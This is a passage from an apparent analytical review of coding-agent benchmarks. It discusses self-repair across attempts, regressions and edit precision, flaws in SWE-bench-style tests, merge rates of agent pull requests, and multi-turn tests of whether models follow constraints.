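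*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that control robots. Moving fixed guidance from the retry prompt to the first prompt, along with a change to the instructions, raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. Success within six attempts rose only from 90.1% to 92.4%. A decay curve for the revised prompts would start higher and probably fall faster, even though the model was the same.

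On some tasks, feedback keeps helping for longer. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a system that repairs software packages that won't build, using each new build's output as feedback. With GPT-5-mini, it repaired 63 of 219 packages within one iteration, 95 within two and 118 within three. Each iteration therefore fixed 29%, 21% and 19% of the packages still broken at that point, so the third was nearly as productive as the second. With Qwen3-max, the rate fell from 15% to 6% and then rose to 8%, although the last two figures are based on only 11 and 14 repairs.

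These rates are often based on few tasks, because each attempt leaves fewer unsolved for the next. In Arimbur's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had seven unsolved problems after its second attempt, so solving one more on the third would raise that attempt's conditional success rate by 14 percentage points. *CP-Agent* deals with this by calculating a lower confidence bound on the success rate at each attempt.

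Models don't necessarily get worse over a long session. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on chains of 20 coding requests. For every model, a constant failure rate per request predicted the share of chains completed without a failure to within 3 percentage points. But harder chains tend to fail early and drop out of the calculation, so the failure rate could rise within individual chains even if the average stays flat.

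### Recognizing a model that is stuck

Some models get stuck. Qwen3 Coder Flash often resubmitted the program that had just failed. Llama 3.1 8B solved 16 more problems with a restart, which suggests that its revisions were worse than fresh attempts. Telling whether a model is stuck or the task is hard requires a comparison on the same task.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares continuing a long session with starting new ones from the same code. GPT-6.1 Sol first spent 8.2 hours rebuilding delta, a tool for displaying changes in code, to match the original program's behavior. Over the next hour, the old session stayed at 776 passing tests out of 949. Of its 55 checks in that hour, 52 concerned syntax highlighting, which accounted for only one of the 173 failing tests. Two new sessions checked many features and passed more tests than the old one within half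 an hour.

The code and the remaining work were identical, so the old session's context must have caused at least part of the difference. That session had settled on a narrow goal before the harness condensed its conversation, so the condensing can't have been the original cause. But on two other projects, the old session kept improving, and a new session's early lead was only about half a point.

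Other evidence on restarts is less clear. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* estimated the benefit of restarting agents after 16 of their 30 permitted model calls, and every confidence interval included zero.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) traces the idea of restarting to work by Luby and colleagues on randomized algorithms whose running times vary enormously, where abandoning an unlucky run can save a lot of time. Restarting a coding agent makes sense if a fresh attempt at that particular task has a better chance of success per dollar than another revision. The decay index starts from the first-attempt success rate over all tasks, which overestimates the chance of solving the hard ones that remain.

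An alternative is to look for signs in the run that the model has stopped making progress. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging GPU code, checks for four: resubmitting the last program, returning to an earlier rejected one, alternating between types of failure, and staying stuck on the same bug. A harness can detect the first two by comparing programs, without fitting a curve or knowing how hard the task is.

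## Does a revision fix the fault without breaking what worked?

Revisions by stronger models usually fix more than they break, but weaker coding agents can leave a project with more failing tests than it had before. Even successful revisions often change far more code than the fix requires. Pass@k and Seq@K count only full passes, so they don't measure either problem.

### Fixing and breaking

A file-processing routine in Django, a Python web framework, crashed when its maximum number of passes was zero. The routine first set a flag inside a loop, and with zero passes the loop never ran. A fix has to set the flag before the loop but still reset it on every pass. *FC-SWE* (2026) compares two patches that both pass the test for this crash. One broke 30 other tests by moving a single line, while the other broke none.

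*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting these two results separately: whether the patch fixes the reported fault, and whether other behavior survives. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, instead combined them into one number:

regression reduction = failing tests before the patch − failing tests after it

Four coding agents tried to fix 404 bugs that each needed edits in several separate places. Claude Code averaged +2.17 and Codex +2.16, but Qwen Code averaged −1.50 and Gemini CLI −2.10. Gemini CLI fully repaired 43% of the bugs, but that success rate doesn't measure the damage its other patches did.

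The combined score, tests fixed minus tests broken, can hide regressions. A patch that fixes three tests and breaks one scores +2, the same as one that fixes two and breaks none. A few very bad patches can also pull down the average. Claude Code made things worse on only seven bugs, but in its worst case it added 80 failing tests.

### How a PAIR-Bench run works

Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, count fixes and breakages separately after every revision. Their benchmark, PAIR-Bench, contains 440 Python programs that people submitted to Codeforces and that gave wrong answers. Each problem has more than 100 hidden tests. A run has five steps:

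1. The candidate model reads the problem and the faulty program and tries to repair it without help.
2. The benchmark runs the hidden tests and groups the ones that fail in a similar way.
3. A second model, GPT-OSS 120B, writes a hint about the largest group.
4. The candidate revises its program, and the benchmark runs all the hidden tests again.
5. If the whole group now passes, the next hint covers another group and is one level weaker. Otherwise, the next hint covers the same group and is one level stronger.

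Steps 2 to 5 repeat until every test passes, no groups remain to try, or the candidate has had ten hints. After three unsuccessful hints on one group, the benchmark moves on to another group. If a later revision breaks a test in a finished group, that group reopens.

The benchmark groups tests together if they run the same lines of a correct reference program, have expected outputs of the same shape (such as a single word or a grid), and fail in the same way (such as a timeout, a crash or a wrong value). If this produces too many groups or very small ones, the benchmark ignores the reference program's lines and, if necessary, the output shape. Le and colleagues don't claim that each group corresponds to one bug.

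Hints have six levels. The table shows them for a program that miscounts duplicate values.

| Level | What the hint reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The symptom | The result is too large, so something may be counted twice. |
| 2 | The type of input | The program fails on inputs with duplicates. |
| 3 | The missing information | The program doesn't keep track of repeated values. |
| 4 | The location | The fault is probably in the loop that updates the count. |
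| 5 | The idea behind the fix | Values seen once need different treatment from values seen several times. |
| 6 | The direction of the fix | Add repeated values to the total instead of overwriting it. |

Even level 6 hints contain no code. The benchmark also checks each hint and regenerates it if it reveals too much for its level.

### Scoring each revision

Six of PAIR-Bench's measures describe the path of a repair:

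- Targeted repair success is the share of tests in the hinted group that the revision fixes.
- Broader repair gain is the number of other failing tests it fixes, divided by all tests.
- Behavior preservation is 1 minus the number of tests it breaks, divided by all tests.
- Progress monotonicity is the share of revisions that leave the pass rate the same or higher.
- Hint efficiency gives each group 7 minus the level of the hint that closed it, or zero if the model never closed it, and averages over the groups.
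- Gap closure is (best pass rate − initial pass rate) / (1 − initial pass rate).

Suppose a program passes four of ten tests after the unaided attempt, and the hint covers three of the six failures. The revision fixes two of those three and one of the other failures but breaks a test that used to pass, so six tests now pass.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted repair success | 2/3 | 0.67 |
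| Broader repair gain | 1/10 | 0.10 |
| Behavior preservation | 1 − 1/10 | 0.90 |
| Gap closure | (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) | 0.33 |

This revision counts as a full success on monotonicity because the pass rate rose, even though one test broke. Hint efficiency can't be measured until the model closes the group or the benchmark stops work on it.

These scores depend partly on their denominators. The revision fixed one of the three failures that the hint didn't cover, but its broader repair gain is only 0.10 because that measure divides by all tests. Le and colleagues take the low broader scores in their results as a sign that most improvements stay within the hinted group. That may be right, but part of the difference arises because the score for the hinted group divides only by the tests in that group.

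Behavior preservation has a similar problem. The revision broke one of the four working tests and still scored 0.90. Breaking all four would have scored 0.60. The fewer tests a program passes before revision, the less its score can fall, so the measure penalizes breakage least in the worst programs.

A model can also get perfect scores for preservation and monotonicity by resubmitting the same program, as Qwen3 Coder Flash often did in Yen and colleagues' tests. So these two measures mean little without targeted repair success. Gap closure uses the best pass rate in the run, so it ignores any later drop.

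Hint efficiency depends partly on the order of the groups. A model that fails three times on its first group gets hints at levels 1, 2 and 3, and then starts its next group at level 3. It can score at most 4 on that second group, even if a level 1 hint would have been enough.

### Results on 440 programs

The table gives percentages, except for hint efficiency, which runs from 0 to 6.

| Model | Fixed before any hint | Fixed within ten hints | Targeted repair | Preservation | Monotonicity | Hint efficiency |
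|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.7 | 99.3 | 71.6 | 98.3 | 90.7 | 4.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.2 | 95.5 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 81.4 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 35.9 | 90.9 | 55.9 | 95.2 | 82.2 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.8 | 85.5 | 56.1 | 94.9 | 76.4 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.7 | 85.9 | 53.5 | 93.7 | 71.6 | 3.21 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 23.0 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 91.3 | 73.2 | 3.29 |
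| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.4 | 79.8 | 49.3 | 92.7 | 76.4 | 3.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 72.0 | 42.6 | 90.2 | 81.2 | 2.76 |

Hints helped every model a great deal and cut the gap between the best and worst from 55 points to 27. The top three kept their order. GPT-4o-mini slipped from fourth to sixth but finished only two programs behind the models that overtook it. Ministral's rise is more notable, since it started seven points behind GPT-4o-mini and ended level with it.

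A revision can score high on preservation and still break several tests, because these programs have many. On a program with 200 tests, DeepSeek's average revision would break about three and Gemma's about 20. Gemma lowered the pass rate in fewer than one in five revisions, so the revisions that did break tests probably broke many at once. In one run that Le and colleagues plot, Gemma's program made substantial progress and then fell to passing no tests. Their ranking puts Gemma last on monotonicity, which contradicts its monotonicity score, the fourth highest of the eight.

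Le and colleagues also had two of the models revise for the same number of turns without hints. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fixed 78.6% of the programs without hints and 95.5% with them, while Qwen3 Coder 30B fixed 57.7% without hints and 90.9% with them. Without hints, Gemini made about 60% of the improvement it made with them, and Qwen about 40%. The study didn't compare revisions with fresh attempts, so its results can't show whether revising without hints worked any better than starting again.

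The final scores also depend on the model that writes the hints, GPT-OSS 120B, which sees the reference program when it writes them. It also produced the reference programs, by repairing the faulty submissions. When DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the hints instead, Llama's final score fell from 85.9% to 75.0% and Mistral Small's from 79.8% to 67.5%. The three models in that check kept their order, but their original scores were far apart.

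None of the eight models was among the strongest of 2026. DeepSeek V3.2 left only three programs unfixed, so the final score can barely distinguish between better models. Hint efficiency leaves more room for improvement, since even DeepSeek was well short of 6.

### Do controlled hints give steadier scores?

Controlling the hints seems to make scores more repeatable. Le and colleagues ran the benchmark three times with their six hint levels and three times with free hints, whose writer could choose what to discuss and how much to reveal. The standard deviation of the final score averaged 0.24 points across models with controlled hints and 1.46 with free hints. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, an average of two swapped places in the final ranking from one run to another with free hints, and none did with controlled hints.

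With only three runs, the ranking probably stayed the same partly by luck. GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Ministral finished within half a point of one another, about as much as each model's score varied between runs. But every model's scores varied less with controlled hints, on all four measures the two settings shared.

However, free hints generally produced better repairs. Gemma's average final score was 80.2% with free hints and 72.2% with controlled ones, and GPT-4o-mini needed 2.4 turns per repair with free hints and 3.7 with controlled ones. Hints are more useful when the writer can point straight to the fault than when the writer must start with the symptom. Controlled hints are better for comparing models, but the resulting scores probably underestimate what a model can do when a colleague simply explains the problem.

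### Edit precision and recall

PAIR-Bench measures what a revision does to the tests but not how much code it changes. Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, measure the edits themselves. They insert bugs into working programs, so they know which lines need to change, and then compute two scores:

edit precision = changed lines that the fixes needed / all lines the model changed

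bug recall = bugs fixed / bugs inserted

To decide whether the model fixed a particular bug, the evaluator takes the model's edit for that bug, adds the known fixes for all the other bugs, and runs the tests. A correct repair therefore counts even if the model missed other bugs. A fix can be a couple of lines longer than the known one without losing precision, as long as it needs the extra lines to work.

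Suppose a program has two one-line bugs. A model that fixes both but also rewrites six other lines has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/8 = 0.25. A model that changes only one line, fixing one bug, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

Zhu, Chai and colleagues tested nine models on 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs. They told every model to make minimal edits. Five of the results follow, in percent.

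| Model | Passed all tests | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 79.0 | 45.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1 | 39.7 | 71.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 70.3 | 65.8 | 77.2 |

The first four models are within about three points of one another on tests passed, but their precision ranges from 40 to 72%. The absolute figures would be higher on an ordinary mix of bugs, because the benchmark leaves out programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. With those included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was 50.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 78.1%.

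Newer models show the same split between pass rate and precision on a smaller set of multi-line bugs, some from real repositories. GPT-5.5 passed on 84.3% of the programs with a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 75.8% with a precision of 77.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 85.1%, and matched Opus on precision, so a high pass rate doesn't require low precision.

### More feedback, bigger edits

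Zhu, Chai and colleagues gave models several attempts at 500 of the single-line programs. In one version the models saw only their earlier failures, and in the other they also saw the tests and error messages. Both versions raised the pass rate and recall over a single attempt, but precision mostly stayed level or fell. Precision was often lower with test feedback than without. Claude Code, which could run the tests, had the highest precision of the systems with test feedback, at only about 50%.

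Fixing more bugs should raise precision, because an unfixed bug adds nothing to the numerator. Precision stayed level because the models also changed more unneeded lines, so they passed more tests partly by editing more of the program. Zhu, Chai and colleagues attribute this to a habit of regenerating code after any failure. Failed fixes that the model never removes may also contribute, because they still count as edits.

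These extra edits can introduce new errors. Of the failing patches that Zhu, Chai and colleagues inspected by hand, 39.2% had fixed every inserted bug and failed only because of a new error.

### Is a correct rewrite a problem?

A rewrite that works is still correct, and someone who only runs the program may not care how many lines changed. Some evidence supports this view. Zhu, Chai and colleagues submitted 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests to LeetCode's official judge, which runs a fuller set of hidden tests and rejected only four. Those four had lower precision on average than the accepted patches, but four cases are too few to show that rewrites are riskier.

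The measures also penalize some good repairs. When a patch passed every test but had imperfect recall, it was usually because the model had correctly restructured the code and the evaluator could no longer match its edits to the bugs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) found a similar problem with edit size. In a blind check of unusually large repairs that passed their tests, 17.7% of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes with no unnecessary changes.

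The other 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, though, which reviewers have to read. In one of Zhu, Lim and Kan's examples, a function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and type conversions that no test required. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with less excess editing in 94.8% of cases. The developers were acquaintances of the researchers and the functions were short, but the result is hardly surprising.

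Large edits are also common in real projects. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that the median system's successful patches contained more than twice as many changes as the developers' own. The paper links this to repeated refinement and to giving the model a lot of surrounding code. It also cites earlier research in which reviewers accepted large patches less often, mainly because they mixed irrelevant changes in with the fix.

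The risk is greatest where tests cover little of the code's behavior. Zhu, Lim and Kan had GPT-5.5 classify 530 heavily over-edited repairs that passed their tests, and it labeled 35% as changing the function's outputs or side effects. Other models agreed only moderately on that label, so the figure is rough. But any such change passed the tests, so a reviewer would have to spot it among many harmless ones.

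Small edits matter most when the existing code mostly works, other people depend on it and someone must approve the change. They matter much less in a throwaway script or a contest solution with thorough tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan exclude new features and planned restructuring from their benchmark because that work is meant to make broad changes. A small edit can be the wrong choice when the program's whole approach is flawed. The agents in *SWE-Residual* often failed because they kept too much of the bad code they inherited.

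A small patch can also break working code, as the single moved line in Django showed. Luo and colleagues found that when they shrank patches by simple methods, including prompting, the shortened patches failed to resolve between 49 and 217 issues that the originals had resolved. A model they trained to trim patches brought the average number of changes close to the developers' level without losing resolved issues.

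Asking a model for smaller edits works in some settings. When Zhu, Lim and Kan asked for as much of the original code as possible to be kept, excess editing fell by about a third and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. The bugs they tested were confined to one or two lines of a short function, where keeping the rest is nearly always right. *CROCODIL* (2026) reports that prompting alone didn't reliably prevent excessive edits, while training a model to make small edits roughly halved their size.

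## What do single-turn tests with one fixed answer miss about constraints?

A constraint is a requirement on how code must behave or be written, such as a request to keep edits small. A benchmark that gives a model one prompt and grades its code against one fixed answer can't show whether the model follows a user's constraints throughout a long session or adjusts when the user changes one. Such benchmarks also reject some correct programs and accept some wrong ones, but better tests would fix much of that without adding turns.

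### The argument

The case against single-turn tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Real work comes with many constraints. Users state some early in a conversation, teams keep others in project files, and some follow from the existing code without anyone writing them down.
2. A single-turn task either spells out a constraint in its prompt or doesn't test it.
3. A model can satisfy a constraint in the prompt just by following instructions, and it can break an untested constraint and still pass.
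4. Therefore, a model can pass without having understood the constraints.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) cites a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose prompt spells everything out. The agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. The prompt lists the features the agent can ignore, warns that Python treats 1 and True as equal, and describes both hidden checks, including the required 5,000-fold speedup. The programming is difficult, but the agent doesn't have to work out what the user wants.

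Here, a model has understood a constraint if it follows the constraint wherever it applies, even when nobody repeats it. Passing any finite set of tests, including one spread over 20 turns, doesn't prove that a model has understood. How often models pass without understanding, and why, matters more than whether they can.

A benchmark can have a single turn, deterministic checks (the same program always gets the same verdict), or tests that come from one reference solution, without having the other two. The argument tends to combine these three properties, but each needs its own evidence.

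### Tests taken from one developer's fix

SWE-bench builds each task from a bug report and the pull request (a proposed code change) that fixed the bug. It runs the test files that the developer changed in that pull request. Some of those tests must go from failing to passing, and the rest must keep passing.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this kind of grading penalizes equally valid solutions, because the tests can depend on the original developer's choices, such as function names and inputs. All six authors work at the software company Tessl, and two of the alternatives they recommend are Tessl's own evaluation methods. They accept that a reference solution is a fair standard when the task is so tightly specified that no other design would be reasonable. SWE-bench also never compares the agent's code with the developer's, so a very different fix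 can pass if the tests check only behavior.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives good evidence that some tests are too strict. It describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate group of software engineers flagged 34.1%. In one task, the prompt's examples put a single space before a vertical bar but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would fail.

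Some faults help the model, because tests that cover too little of the feature can pass an incorrect solution. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers most often chose this as the main problem, and the pipeline chose it for 4.1%. About a quarter of the benchmark instead has tests that are too strict or prompts that omit a requirement or mislead, all of which can fail a correct solution. The pipeline may have missed more of the tests that are too lenient because it used failed attempts to find suspicious tasks.

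The best models pass 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after finding that the older benchmark was increasingly contaminated, but has since withdrawn the recommendation.

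### Wrong patches that pass

Gorinova and colleagues also cite figures from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which examined 877 passing patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. It found that 7.8% of passing patches fail tests that developers wrote, and 29.6% behave differently from the reference.

The 7.8% arises because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each project, 68 of the 877 patches failed. A benchmark could avoid this error by running all of a project's existing tests.

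For the 29.6%, they had a language model write new tests that would pass with one patch and fail with the other. It succeeded for 260 patches. Wang and colleagues then examined 77 of these by hand:

- 22 were wrong.
- 4 were correct.
- 51 could not be judged, mostly because the bug report didn't say which behavior was right.

The 29.6% is not an error rate. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, and that counting them as correct raises the tools' scores by about six points.

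One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In one mode, the library's check for imaginary coordinates mistakenly rejected ordinary points. The patch turned off the check in that mode, which fixed the reported bug but let through points whose coordinates really were imaginary. Rejecting those points was part of the library's existing behavior, although the bug report didn't list it as a requirement.

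These figures show tests accepting wrong code, while the complaint was that tests reject valid code. Relying on a single reference solution can cause both problems. Developers write tests to confirm their own change, so the tests may require details specific to that change and miss mistakes the developer didn't make.

Patches that pass the tests can also fall short of a project's standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not merge about half of the test-passing patches, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions. If only about 11% of passing patches are wrong, the maintainers must have rejected a good deal of working code, though the 11% figure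 comes from a study of different agents.

METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after a review. The study therefore also shows a drawback of allowing only one turn, since a maintainer's comment might have been enough for the agents to fix many of those patches.

### Acceptance of agents' pull requests

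Gorinova and colleagues write that maintainers of real projects accept 35 to 64% of agents' pull requests, well below the best benchmark scores of over 70%. They say the rates come from a collection of 456,000 pull requests, but in the source, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), the rates come from only 7,122 of those pull requests, in 856 popular projects.

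The rates also depend heavily on which pull requests count. In the table below, the first column of figures includes pull requests that were still open when Li and colleagues collected the data, and the second excludes them. The third comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which used a larger version of that dataset but kept only closed pull requests with at least one review or comment from someone else.

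| Author | Accepted, all (%) | Accepted, decided only (%) | Accepted, closed and discussed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8 | 82.7 | Not included |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Claude Code | 52.5 | 61.6 | 71.9 |
| Cursor | 51.4 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Devin | 48.9 | 50.3 | 61.6 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2 | 54.3 | 68.0 |

Copilot's acceptance rate ranges from 38% to 68% depending on the sample. In the first two columns, every agent has a lower rate than the human developers. Comparing agents with humans is fairer than comparing acceptance rates with benchmark scores, because even people who know a project well don't get everything merged.

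Acceptance is also a poor test of whether an agent understood a project's constraints, since 58% of the agents' pull requests had no explicit review. The data come from the first half of 2025, when several of these agents were new. A later study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), found higher merge rates for Claude, Copilot and Devin in the last quarter it covered than in the first.

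### State the constraint or hide it?

Fixing a benchmark's tests creates a new problem. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, the blogger jonathanpgabor describes asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. The program passed some simple tests, but it also let users save and modify files outside the project's folder, which the instructions hadn't ruled out.

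A stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, made the same mistake in 75% of a small number of runs. A hidden test for this mistake would penalize the model for missing a requirement nobody had stated. Adding the requirement to the prompt would make the test fair, but then the model would no longer have to think of the risk itself. After enough such fixes, the benchmark measures how well a model carries out complete instructions. The post recommends leaving out some requirements that would be obvious to a human developer.

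A reader replied that a sensible developer might leave this protection out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. The objection is reasonable because a requirement that seems obvious to one developer may be optional to another.

There are at least two ways out of this dilemma. The first is to test constraints that the prompt leaves out but the project makes clear. If every neighboring file follows the same convention, an agent can find it by reading them, so a test for it is fair. OpenAI's audit likewise separated ambiguity that the surrounding code could resolve from requirements a model had no way to discover. The Git example is difficult partly because there was no existing code to consult.

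The second is to let the agent ask questions, as Pan and colleagues did with a simulated user who knew the missing details. An agent that asks whether the program should protect outside files has noticed the issue, whatever the answer is. Asking would also help with cases like the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues couldn't judge.

### Unstated constraints in a single prompt

FrontierCode uses the first approach. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent being tested gets an informal request, and a rubric with some blocking checks measures whether its code is good enough to merge.

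The criteria include what Cognition calls thoroughness conditions, which the agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Other unstated expectations include reusing the project's existing components and writing tests that would catch a bug.

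Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% on the previous version to 23.9%, and from third place to sixth among the eight models listed. Cognition has a conflict of interest in ranking its own model, but its model did not do well here.

The new version's tasks are also much larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average, so the low scores don't show how often models miss unstated constraints. Separate scores for the thoroughness criteria would be more informative than the total.

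FrontierCode also relies less on the original developer's fix. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle mistakes. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole in the merged code.

This benchmark shows that a single-prompt task can fairly test a constraint that the prompt leaves out, so the second premise is false as stated.

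### Constraints that last or change

A single prompt can't show whether an agent still follows a rule eight requests later. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MTAC-IFBench* on 100 software projects, with an average of seven user requests per project. A project policy file sets at most eight constraints at the start, and each request can add or replace up to two. After every turn, the benchmark checks all the constraints then in force.

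The paper counts 91 constraints per project, but it counts the same rule again on each turn. A project with seven turns has at most 22 different rules. These include backing up a file before changing it, writing exactly four comment lines in each code file, and ending every reply with "meow~". Many of the rules have no practical purpose, so the benchmark measures memory and obedience more than understanding of why a rule exists.

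The table shows the six models for which the paper also reports whether the finished software worked. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Constraints met, turns 1–2 | Constraints met, turns 9–10 | Constraints met, all turns | Turns with every constraint met | Required functions working at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 8.7 | 90.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 81.3 | 72.2 | 76.5 | 8.9 | 83.0 |
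| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6 | 67.7 | 74.7 | 6.4 | 79.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.7 | 62.5 | 73.2 | 7.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 11.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 73.3 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 2.0 | 66.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than a point behind Claude Opus 4.6 in the first two turns but 18 points behind in turns 9 and 10. A single-turn test would have missed nearly all of the later gap. Some of each model's decline may come from harder projects, since only the longer ones reach turn 9, but both models worked on the same projects.

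The low share of turns with every constraint met largely reflects how many constraints there are. An average turn has 13, so a model with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only 5.5% of the time. When each item is counted separately, Gemini and Qwen met a slightly higher share of their constraints than of their functional requirements. Claude delivered 90.2% of the required functions but met only 78.6% of the constraints, so a test of the finished software alone would have missed many of its violations.

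Results also varied by type of constraint. Models nearly always used the right file encoding and put files in the right place. They did much worse with exact quantities, rules for coordinating several steps, and project-wide naming or design rules.

Models kept to the policy file better over time than to constraints in the user's messages, perhaps partly because the policy file never changed. But in a smaller test on 30 projects, Wen and colleagues moved the same constraints from the policy file to the system prompt or the user's first message, and models usually complied best when the constraints were in the policy file. When constraints came in the user's messages, models had more trouble with those that replaced an earlier rule than with those that added a new one, perhaps because the old rule was still in the conversation.

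Replaced constraints are the clearest reason to test over several turns. The agent has to recognize that an instruction it has already followed no longer applies, and a single-turn test can't check this because it has no earlier instruction to replace.

The highest overall score, 80.4%, went to GLM-5.2, a model made by Zhipu AI, where several of the paper's authors work.

### Repairing a broken constraint

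Models can fix many violations once someone points them out. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces MultiCodeIF, which has 2,021 short coding tasks with explicit requirements, such as using a particular data structure or naming style. It also defines a score for repairs:

IFRepair@k = tasks that meet every constraint after k rounds of repair / all tasks

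In IFRepair@k, k counts the repairs after the first attempt, so IFRepair@4 allows five attempts, the same number as Seq@5. After each failure, the model receives the original prompt, its last program and the constraint it broke.

| Rounds of repair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 77.6 |
| 4 | 83.4 | 78.6 |

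Claude fixed about 22%, 18%, 25% and 6% of its remaining failures in the four rounds. The feedback only repeated information from the prompt, unlike in the Seq@K tests where failing cases revealed a missing detail. IFRepair therefore measures whether a model can act on a reminder, and a model that needs one every time can still score high. The study didn't compare these repairs with fresh attempts.

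Six models had an average success rate of 71.3% at fitting in with surrounding code, which the paper classes as an implicit constraint, and 46.8% on explicit requirements for a function's inputs and outputs. These results don't fully match the abstract's claim that models do well on explicit constraints and struggle with implicit or abstract ones. However, the prompt includes the surrounding code, so fitting in with it is arguably not an implicit constraint. The two rates also may not be comparable, because a model judge graded that category, while rules graded most of the input and output requirements.

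### Turning a requirement into a check

Asking an agent to recognize violations also tests whether it has understood a requirement. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a requirement in ordinary language, the project's code and one implementation of the feature. Each agent had to write checks that would reject any program that broke the requirement and accept any that met it, along with inputs to run the checks on.

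The 291 tasks come from 13 Python projects. The benchmark scores an agent's checks by running them on three kinds of program: the correct original, a version that breaks the requirement, and at least one version that differs from the original only where the requirement allows it. Checks count as faithful if they reject the broken version and accept all the others.

| Agent | Caught the violation (%) | Rejected a correct program (%) | Faithful (%) |
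|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 62.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8 | 23.0 | 61.9 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3 | 20.6 | 50.2 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7 | 26.8 | 45.0 |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. Even that figure may be too high, because the checks might reject correct programs that the benchmark didn't include. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most violations but also rejected more correct programs than GLM-5.3, so the two scored almost the same.

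The agents often treated the implementation they were shown as the standard, although their instructions told them to follow the written requirement. On 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues showed the agents the broken version instead of the correct one, and the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, it fell from 52% to 21%, and many of its checks then accepted the broken program and rejected the correct one.

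SpecGuardBench also shows that tests can miss violations of a stated requirement. Every broken version in it passes the original test suite for its feature. These versions were chosen because they pass, so they don't show how often agents write such code.

These results show a weakness in handling requirements, though an agent might write correct code and still be bad at writing checks for it. They come from a benchmark with one request per task and deterministic scoring. The benchmark avoids the problem of a single reference by including correct programs that differ from the reference.

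### Are deterministic checks the problem?

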